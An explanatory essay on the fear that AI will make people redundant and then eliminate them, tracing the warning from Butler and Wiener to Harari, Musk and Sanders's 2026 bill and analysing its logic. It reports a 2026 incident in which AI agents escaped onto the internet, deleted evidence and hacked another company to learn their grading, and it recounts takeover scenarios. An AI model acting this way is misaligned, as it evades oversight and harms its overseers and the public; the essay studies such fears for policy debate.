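# The fear that machines will make people redundant and eliminate them, as a reason for governing AI

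## What does the warning say?

Since the nineteenth century, writers, scientists and politicians have warned that machines able to do everything people do would take people's work, then their power, and perhaps eventually their lives. The warning now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), and many of those who give it want governments to restrict what companies may build. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said on the floor of the United States Senate in early December 2026 that AI "could escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity", as Giella reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

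The speech also covered jobs, privacy, democracy and the emotional well-being of children. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes the senator's bill, which would ban the development of superintelligence (roughly, AI that outdoes people at all mental work) and pause other advanced systems until new safeguards exist.

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an essay for the Wall Street Journal, Sanders combined the worries even more closely, writing that AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race". "Kills" is literal only for the human race, and evidence that AI eliminates jobs is not evidence that it will kill people. In a Guardian essay, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders raised the worries separately, asking how people would eat if AI replaced nearly 100 million American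 jobs within a decade, whether a handful of billionaires should decide how the change happens, and whether machines smarter than people could end human control of the planet.

### Work, power and life

The warning contains at least three claims: people will lose their economic use, they will lose power, and they will die.

People are redundant when machines do everything that anyone needs people for, better or more cheaply. A haulage firm reaches that point when software drives its trucks, robots load them, and no worker could live on a wage low enough to undercut the machines. Full redundancy would put every employer in that position. Sanders quotes Elon Musk as saying that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Bill Gates as saying that humans won't be needed "for most things". Gates's forecast, unlike Musk's, leaves some work that people could be paid to do.

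Disempowerment is people's lasting loss of the ability to steer their societies, whether or not they survive. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives an example in which elections continue but the winners decide nothing, because they have all but promised voters to approve whatever an AI adviser recommends.

Elimination means the death of all or nearly all people, whether intended, as a side effect, or through neglect. If solar panels took over the world's farmland and people starved, that would count, even if nobody meant to kill them. The definition excludes a population that dwindles because people stop having children. Critch and Tsimerman, who study AI and mathematics at Berkeley and Toronto, also leave that case aside, because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

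Any one of these could happen without the others. People could have no work that anyone would pay them to do, yet still control their governments and live well on dividends or a state income. They could lose control of their governments and go on living, as conquered populations often do. They could also die without first becoming redundant, if a terrorist group used AI to design a plague while factories still needed workers.

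### The machines in question

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. For example, a single system would prove theorems better than the best mathematicians and bargain better than the best negotiators. Superintelligence is different from redundancy. A superintelligence without robots would leave plumbers in work, while cheap machines of middling ability might replace most employees.

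The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 uses a wider definition. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Because either condition is enough, a system that was mediocre at poetry and law could still fall under the ban if it were good enough at, say, building weapons. The ability to disempower humanity is also sufficient for prohibition, so nobody has to show that a system could kill everyone.

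An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. An agent asked to find a flaw in a program runs the program, reads the errors, writes an attack, and tries again if the attack fails. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) recounts an incident from the summer of 2026 involving agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had given the agents very hard tasks and meant to keep them off the internet. More than 1,000 agents got online anyway, exchanged tens of thousands of messages, deleted evidence, and broke into another company's computers to learn how their work would be graded.

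Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself onto machines its makers cannot reach. The OpenAI incident is better described as a failure of oversight, because the agents did things nobody had authorised and the company found out only afterwards. In a full loss of control, people might know what was happening and still be unable to do anything about it.

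Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its makers or users intend. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Hinton said that a moderately intelligent AI system told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so as to have a better world to live in. But a system can work out what people meant without caring about their well-being, and Hinton thinks the "main concern" of present systems is to achieve whatever goal someone gives them.

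### Who would do the eliminating

Critch and Tsimerman classify imagined human extinctions by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or an AI system. For the fear of redundancy, the three human cases can be treated as one, since each involves people who command machines and use them against other people. That leaves three possibilities, in which the intent belongs to nobody, to people, or to an AI system.

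One is an AI system with its own aims. This is Hinton's version, and it doesn't involve malice. An AI system working towards a goal that people gave it derives subgoals, and people may be an obstacle to some of them. A system much smarter than its users would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". Critch and Tsimerman's story of this kind comes closest to a pure case of people being made redundant and then eliminated. In it, AI systems that already run most companies and have won a war for control of the world quietly build a robot economy with "no further need for humans". They then harvest the living world, including people, for building materials and fuel.

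Another possibility is that the owners of the machines might eliminate people. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016) reports a 2016 talk in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave an early outline of this danger. As "a distant possibility", Harari described a superclass of humans who control the new technologies and a "useless class" whose jobs machines do better. In 2026 some commentators argued that people should fear the owners rather than AI itself. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worried more about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, blamed the super-rich and described AI as a new tool in their long-standing pursuit of power and profit.

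The human killers in Critch and Tsimerman's stories are more varied, and they seldom kill people for being surplus. A robotics company under attack from governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. Terrorists rehearse the end of the world in a simulator until they have removed the mistakes from their plan. Redundancy enters the story about states indirectly. Automation makes each country self-sufficient, trade shrinks, and governments come to regard other countries as expendable. Escalating responses between automated border defences then lead to a general war.

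A competitive process that nobody directs can also eliminate people. Critch and Tsimerman's story of such a process begins with ordinary purchases. Businesses hand their correspondence to language models because the models are more patient, and middle-class professionals buy robots because their colleagues have them. Robots acquire legal rights, join the workforce, and become the main producers and consumers, so share prices no longer track human prosperity. People also become a minority of voters. Covering fields with solar panels now pays better than growing food, pollution that is harmless to machines goes unchecked, and most of the people still alive starve within a few years. Robots kill some violent protesters, but no one in the story aims to kill humanity. Researchers call the slow loss of human influence in the middle of the story "gradual disempowerment".

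It matters in practice which of these a speaker means. Perfect alignment, meaning machines do exactly what their owners intend, would remove the danger from AI with its own aims, but it would not stop an owner who intended harm and might well make that owner stronger.

### The argument in five steps

People who give the warning often leave out the middle of it. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, a blogger who shares the concern, complained that much of the discussion jumps from machines becoming far more intelligent than people to machines exterminating them, as if every step between were self-evident. Written out, the argument goes like this:

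1. Machines can do all that people do, more cheaply.
2. The machines, or the people who own them, hold the means of power: money, weapons, energy, food, communications.
3. Whoever holds that power places too little value on people for their own sake.
4. Keeping people costs more than removing or neglecting them.
5. Nothing stops it.

The conclusion is that governments must act first.

The leading AI companies plan to build machines with the abilities the argument describes. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI, describes the companies' stated goal as AI "general enough to do anything a human can do". The argument includes the words "more cheaply" because a machine that could do a nurse's job at ten times the cost would displace no nurses.

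Much of ordinary people's power over their rulers depends on the rulers needing them. Governments, for example, hesitate to go to war partly because they fear how the public will react to the dead, and Sanders asks in a Guardian essay what happens to that hesitation when robots replace the soldiers. The reasoning is more direct when the fear is of AI itself. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in late 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people, as Giella reported.

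In the step about value, "too little" is a weaker condition than hatred or even complete indifference. Cook supposes that a superintelligence would have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders, and most people bear ants no ill will. If owners hold the power, the step becomes a claim about the character of a small group of people. In a competitive process, nobody in particular holds the power. Plenty of managers and voters may care about people a great deal, but a firm that spends money on that care falls behind one that doesn't, and the caring stops having any effect.

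According to the warning, low regard for people leads to deaths because keeping people alive takes resources and carries risks. People occupy land, eat, use energy and need clean air, and they may also resist or try to switch the machines off. The argument does not require anybody to want to kill people, since they could die from neglect alone, which can take no effort or resources.

"Nothing stops it" means that no law, rival power, scruple among the owners or restraint built into the machines prevents the outcome. This also explains the word "first" in the conclusion. Once machines or their owners hold the means of power, a government can no longer intervene, so on this argument the only useful time to act is before anyone can be sure that the danger is real. Sanders accepted this in the December speech, when he allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced but thought it better to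 be "safe than sorry". Hundreds of public figures likewise asked for a prohibition in advance when they signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The five steps support such demands only if governments can prevent the outcome and the risk outweighs the drawbacks of prevention.

Someone can accept several of the steps and reject the rest, and small doubts add up. A person who thought each step 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, would put the whole chain at 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. (The figure of 80 percent is only an illustration.)

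### Two meanings of "useless"

The warning gets much of its persuasive force from the word "useless", which can mean "of no use to others" or "of no worth". Newborn babies and patients in comas are of no use to any employer, yet hardly anyone concludes that their lives are worth nothing. The first step of the argument, about what machines can do, implies only that people will have nothing to offer that a buyer would pay for. The later step, about how the powerful value people, requires somebody to regard people as worthless. People who make the argument often move from the first meaning to the second without giving a reason.

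A passage by Harari that TED published shows how easily a forecast about the labour market can become something close to a judgment of people's worth. He starts with a class of people who will be unemployable as well as unemployed, and calls them "devoid of any economic, political or even artistic value".

One reasonable way to link redundancy to elimination is to predict how others will think. Someone who gives the warning can believe that every human life has worth and still expect an owner, or a machine, to value people only for their usefulness. The fear then depends on a factual claim about how those in power will reason, and that claim needs its own evidence.

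At other times Harari keeps the two senses apart. Smith's account for the BMJ raises the possibility that the useless class might spend its days playing football, travelling, reading poetry and discussing philosophy, all of which people value without being paid for them. Harari replied that "once you lose economic power you lose political power", so they would have no say in whether that life continued. He did not dispute that it would be worth living.

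## Who gave the warning before 2023, and what did they ask for?

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, gave the earliest well-known version of the warning in *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he sent to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the pen name Cellarius. He applied Darwin's theory to clocks and steam engines, and wrote that people were "creating our own successors". In his account, the machines take over but still need people, who become to them what the horse and the dog are to us.

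Butler expected human life under machines to be fairly comfortable. Machines would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, so they would look after people roughly as farmers look after sheep, but without slaughtering them. He added that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. Most later versions of the warning begin at the point where machines no longer need people.

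Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine. If this was impossible, he wrote, then human servitude to machines had already begun. It is hard to read this as a policy proposal, because in the same letter he imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines". *Mocking AI Panic*, an article on the history of such fears, also describes *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which he returned to the theme, as a satire. But later writers made his point about servitude in earnest, arguing that people who depend on a machine can't simply get rid of it.

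Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". His reasons, quoted in *Irony with a Point*, were that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He imagined intellectuals losing their jobs, and was partly teasing them. He thought such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and proposed no remedy.

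### Wiener's two fears

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was first concerned about wages. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* predicted that automation would leave the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. In a passage that Radical Notes later republished as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he complained that union officials were "totally unprepared" for questions about the existence of labour. In a 1949 essay that Markoff quotes in the New York Times, Wiener foresaw "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories adopted the new machines and kept valuing people as they already did.

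In this warning, the danger comes from employers and the way they value people. Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. But manufacturing employment in the United States kept rising, with interruptions, until 1979.

Wiener answered this first fear by calling for a society that valued people for something other than what they could sell. He also refused to give a copy of a wartime paper to an engineer working on guided missiles, in a letter the Atlantic Monthly printed in 1947. In his 1956 autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he described deciding to turn from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines.

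By 1960 Wiener was worried about the machines themselves. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began from checkers programs that learned to beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play, so the old reassurance that a machine can only do what somebody has put into it was false. Wiener did not think such machines were cleverer than people in general, but he argued that a person can stop a machine only after understanding what it is doing, and a fast enough machine will have finished by then.

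Wiener gave two examples of machines pursuing a goal their owners didn't really want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner found out. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to train on war games, because nobody could survive enough real wars to teach it. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire. This problem, now called alignment, does not depend on whether the machine needs people, since the bottle factory does its damage while it still needs its owner. Wiener asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead, but he did not ask for a law.

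### Minsky and the pets

A journalist attributed the best-known line of the next decade to Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI as a field. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up it to shove off a block. According to the article, Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. He reportedly also said that once computers got control, people might be unable to take it back and would live only as long as the machines let them: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

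The quotation is best treated as Darrach's version of Minsky's views. According to histories of AI, Minsky believed Life had misquoted him on the three to eight years. The pets line also appears in a bleaker form in American Heritage (2001), which dates it to 1967 and has Minsky say that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

Darrach reports that Minsky and a colleague, Seymour Papert, wanted the problem of control solved before anyone put computers in charge of systems a society needs to survive. Unplugging them afterwards would not work, because switching off a system that runs a country's economy or defence would be "like cutting off its food supply", and the Russians were only three years behind. Minsky also said he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again". In 1970, then, it was up to the researchers and their funders to make sure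 control came before deployment.

### Kaczynski's superfluous masses

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, argued, as none of these people had, that a ruling class might kill everyone else because it no longer needed them. He killed three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto to try to end the bombings.

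Five years later, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted one passage of it in Wired magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls finding the passage in an advance copy of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who named the passage's author only on the next page. Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written the passage.

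Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, so no human effort is necessary. Then either the machines make their own decisions or some people keep control of them. In the first case, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the system is too complicated for people to run and turning it off "would amount to suicide". This happens without people surrendering power or machines seizing it. The argument extends Minsky's point about the food supply to an entire society.

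In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large machines. Everyone else is easier to hold down because techniques of control have improved, and is "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite may "simply decide to exterminate the mass of humanity". A humane one may use propaganda or biology to lower the birth rate until most of humanity dies out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" may keep everyone fed, healthy and supplied with wholesome hobbies, and treat anyone still dissatisfied, leaving people with the status of domestic animals.

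Kaczynski's account is the clearest early statement of the step from redundancy to elimination. In it, redundancy removes only one of the elite's reasons for keeping people alive, so whether they die depends on whether the elite has another. Only the ruthless elite kills people; the liberal one leaves them alive but powerless. Kaczynski doesn't estimate how likely each kind of elite is to be in charge. He also doesn't explain why people would be much of a burden to owners whose machines do all the work, although the whole danger from the ruthless elite depends on this.

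He had little reason to settle these questions, because he found the gentle future intolerable too. He ranked freedom and dignity above a long life. He wanted to "dump the whole stinking system" through a worldwide revolution against industrial technology, and he accepted the risk that dictators would dominate the world as a result.

### Joy's own argument

Joy called Kaczynski's actions "criminally insane" but saw "some merit in the reasoning". He read the passage as describing unintended consequences, like the resistant bacteria bred by the overuse of antibiotics. That reading fits the scenario in which people slowly drift into dependence on machines, but not the one in which a ruthless elite kills people on purpose. Joy did not pursue the second scenario.

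He found a closer match in Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who thought that robots would eventually succeed humanity. Moravec compared people to South America's marsupials, most of which, he said, died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in better-adapted northern mammals. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, incidentally pushing prices "beyond human reach". People would then die because they could not afford the necessities of life, even without malice or a ruling class.

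Unlike marsupials, people can levy taxes, and Moravec himself said that governments could use robot labour to support the human population "in high style", perhaps for a long while. He also thought that people's main job in the twenty-first century would be to pass laws obliging the robot industries to be "nice". He was therefore asking for regulation before most of the people who dreaded the outcome he predicted.

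The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) noted that Joy was chiefly concerned with self-replication, although sensationalists had seized on the Kaczynski quotation. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that copies itself can multiply out of control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought the new technologies would need only knowledge, so a small group or even one person could cause mass destruction. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030. From there it would be "only a small step" to robots that made improved copies of themselves, and Butler's condition would no longer hold.

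The title of Joy's essay suggests a different argument from the one he mostly makes, because an engineered plague could kill people whether or not machines had made them redundant. The essay is good evidence that a prominent technologist feared extinction, but it adds little support to the claim that becoming useless would lead to human extinction.

### Relinquishment

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He chose it because he saw problems with the alternatives. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as an artificial immune system against runaway microscopic machines, could malfunction and attack living things.

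Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States had unilaterally stopped developing them because it reasoned that they were hard to invent but easy to copy. Conventions in 1972 and 1993 extended the bans on biological and chemical weapons, respectively, to other countries. Joy admitted that the new case was harder. Nuclear work divided fairly well into civilian and military parts, and test explosions were easy to detect. Robotics and genetics were commercial from the start, so inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets. He said scientists would also need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

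A promise that inspectors verify is a kind of regulation, so this already goes beyond abstention. The precedent is also weaker than Joy made it sound. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a very large secret germ-weapons programme. American restraint may well have been wise, but it did not stop the Soviet programme.

Some of the replies Joy received offered only reassurance. Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgment Joy respected more than almost anyone's, said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about people merging with machines, so he didn't address Moravec's argument about prices or Kaczynski's about an elite. Others told Joy that experts had already written about all this, which was true but had no bearing on whether the experts were right.

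Brown and Duguid (2000) replied more substantially in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. John Seely Brown ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear reactor in every home. This never happened, because protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours of damaged power stations greatly slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had just met similar resistance. They thought Joy had left society's response out of his account and had counted "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial.

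Brown and Duguid also thought that robots were no threat because machines could not learn in any significant way and fell far short of a five-year-old's language and common sense. Machines now learn, converse and write software, so that argument no longer holds. Their argument about society has held up better, but it supports warnings as well as reassurance. They argued that Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted by raising the alarm, and they thanked Joy for doing the same. On that view, society controls a technology because enough people become frightened of it and act.

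Brown and Duguid's argument has a gap when it comes to people becoming redundant. Voters, customers and workers could slow nuclear power because their cooperation was needed, but Kaczynski's elite doesn't need anyone's cooperation. If Brown and Duguid are right about how societies restrain technology, the restraint has to come while ordinary people's cooperation is still needed.

### From abstention to regulation

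The warning became respectable in 2014, largely because prominent scientists were giving it. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last", as *Mocking AI Panic* recounts. That December, Hawking told the BBC that machines would redesign themselves at an increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be "superseded". Turing had used the same word on the radio in 1951. Hawking's reasoning is close to Moravec's, but it relies on evolution where Moravec's relies on the market.

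In January 2015 Hawking, Elon Musk and a large number of AI researchers signed an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories wanted more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", but did not ask for a law or for anyone to stop building AI. Later that month Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he was "concerned about super intelligence" and did not understand why some people weren't. Unlike Kaczynski, Gates did not think the loss of jobs was what made the machines dangerous. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and placed the danger a few decades later.

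Yuval Noah Harari returned to the danger posed by the machines' owners in *Homo Deus*, which appeared in Hebrew in 2015 and in English in 2016 and is the source of the phrase "useless class". He argued that twentieth-century governments built hospitals and schools for the poor partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers. Once armies and factories can do without the poor, an elite may see no point in paying for their health. This would be neglect rather than extermination, and it is more plausible than Kaczynski's version in at least one respect, because the elite would only have to stop spending money.

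The comparison with exploitation comes from Harari's next book, *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), where he wrote that it is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation. Exploited workers can strike because their exploiters need their work, which gives them leverage that people whom nobody needs lack. This is a claim about bargaining power, and it doesn't follow that an irrelevant person lives worse than an exploited one. A pensioner with a secure income is in many ways better off than a miner in 1850, but Harari doubts that irrelevant people would have that security. *Homo Deus* ends with questions for the reader rather than a proposed law.

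Some people feared both the machines and their owners. Wiener warned first about employers and, about a decade later, about machines. Hawking warned about machines first. Within a year, in October 2015, he wrote on Reddit that most people could end up "miserably poor" if machines produced everything and their owners successfully lobbied against sharing the wealth. But sharing the wealth would not address the danger of a machine that redesigns itself.

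Musk did the most to turn the warning into a demand for regulation. At MIT in October 2014, he compared building AI to "summoning the demon" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. He also helped develop the technology, co-founding OpenAI in December 2015. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that robots would be able to do everything better than people and that AI was a "fundamental existential risk" to civilisation. He argued that governments usually regulate after a disaster, and that with AI this would be too late.

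Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would want rules before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk replied that a regulator's first job would be to find out. This was reasonable, but he did not say what the regulator should then forbid.

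## Which public figures give the warning now, and who rejects it?

By March 2023 Musk was more specific about what a regulator should forbid. He signed the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By early May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Two shorter collective statements, in May 2023 and October 2025, described the danger differently.

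### Three collective texts

The pause letter asks whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. These questions cover both redundancy and loss of control, but the letter's main text never uses the words "death" or "extinction". "Replace" might hint at them, although machines could replace people at work without killing them.

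During the proposed pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write safety rules, and independent auditors were to check that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Much of this would appeal even to people who thought talk of extinction was nonsense, which probably helps explain the range of people who signed. They included Harari, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of inflated claims about AI. None of the leading laboratories carried out the pause.

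The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is one 22-word sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention jobs, how the extinction would happen, or what anyone should forbid. The organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted a short statement to overcome this.

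A short sentence also gives signatories little to object to. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter, all signed. Hinton, Gates and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed too. Signatories from outside the industry included Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the text, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, "but notably not Meta".

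Someone could sign that sentence because they feared a terrorist's engineered plague, a war between automated armies, or a superintelligence with its own aims. The signatures are good evidence that the signatories thought extinction by AI worth preventing, but no evidence that they expected redundancy to cause it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed "disempowerment" with misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks, and separately mentioned the risk that future AI systems might threaten human existence.

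The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, lists concerns "ranging from human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", through lost freedom, dignity and control, to national security risks and "even potential human extinction". The concerns range in severity, but the statement does not claim that obsolescence would lead to extinction. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

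Those conditions do not cover the fears equally. If a superintelligence did exactly what its owners told it and made every worker in the world redundant, scientists could still honestly agree that it was safe and controllable. Only the condition about public consent could then block it, so anyone who signed mainly out of fear of economic obsolescence was relying on the public to refuse.

The statement drew people from well outside technology. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) names figures from royalty, business and the populist right in its headline. Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist in 2017. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired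 admiral Mike Mullen, the actor Stephen Fry, two evangelical leaders, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, almost 65,000 people signed within the month, and the count later passed 71,000. The prominent names that the institute publicised do not include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

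Members of this wide coalition signed for different reasons. Prince Harry said that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". Harari thought superintelligence would probably break the "operating system of human civilization". Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a request for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction. His description is milder than the text, which uses the word "prohibition" and includes a condition unrelated to safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the institute's poll results. He said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll found only that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95 percent could include people who want the race with rules, or who have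 no opinion.

Prominent economists have since raised the worry about work in a statement whose title does not mention killer machines. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, initially signed *We Must Act Now* in July 2026. They argued that AI could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but much faster, and asked for research and preparation.

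### Chickens, cows and chimpanzees

Harari has given versions of all these fears, and in 2026 he put the loss of control first. At a public event in London in October, he said there was no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and added, "Chickens don't control humans" (The Nerve, *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). He argues that AI differs from the printing press and the atom bomb because those are tools that do nothing until a person decides to use them, while AI can make decisions by itself.

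The claim about chickens is too strong. Hinton has pointed to one exception, the baby, which gets its much cleverer mother to do a great deal for it. Dull kings have also commanded brilliant ministers. And chickens did not design humans, whereas people design AI systems and can try to shape the goals of those systems. The comparison makes continued control look difficult, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

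The chicken comparison also illustrates redundancy poorly, because people keep more than 20 billion chickens alive for their usefulness. The same is true of the cows in another of Harari's comparisons, reported in Russian by IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари* in October 2026. A cow knows that humans exist, but it could never understand the money and markets on which its life depends. According to the report, Harari thinks the threat is that AI, a "born bureaucrat", may run banks and government offices in ways that people understand no better, not that robots will shoot people in the streets. People would then lose power without being eliminated, which is close to what Butler imagined in 1863.

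Harari came closer to the fear of redundancy in an interview published in August by the Slovenian magazine Mladina, *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026). Asked whether capitalism could survive if human labour became superfluous, Harari replied that nothing in the theory of capitalism requires people. He said AI companies could accumulate capital and spend it on more AI agents, which would explore the galaxy and settle other planets. In its introduction, the magazine wrote that Harari explains why humanity should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. That comparison is the magazine's wording, but Harari did say in the interview that such companies do not care about compassion, empathy or democracy.

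He does not think the outcome is settled. He told Mladina that people in the nineteenth century heard the economy would collapse without child labour, but the public still decided that 11-year-olds should not work in mines. When Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, asked him in London whether AI development should stop or pause, he said this was "obviously not what we advocate". He wanted companies to use existing AI in medicine and transport and to give up the race to superintelligence. This is roughly compatible with the pause letter he had signed, which also targeted larger models rather than AI in general.

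Musk now makes the same kind of comparison but draws almost the opposite conclusion. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that it could then do everything better than people, "apart from being human perhaps". He thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten years, since nobody would expect chimpanzees to be in charge of humans. Yet he expected "amazing abundance", and said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". When she pressed him on whether robots might still wipe out humanity, he talked about the heat death of the universe. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he agrees that his philosophy is to "enjoy the ride".

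Musk accepts that people will become redundant and lose control, and he doubts that anyone can do much about either. Yet The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he wants governments to "issue people cheques" once work is optional, which assumes that governments will still control something important. If people have lost control, the cheques will depend on the goodwill of the machines or their owners, and he offered no reason to count on it. He also proposed that the leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should spend a week or two inspecting each other's models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. That is a much shorter delay than the six-month pause he called for in 2023.

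Harari answered him the following month. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the exchange, Harari agreed that on present trends AI will quite probably overtake people within ten years and take control, but he rejected the idea that this was inevitable. He said the heads of AI companies often call it inevitable, which relieves them of responsibility for the result.

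### The researchers

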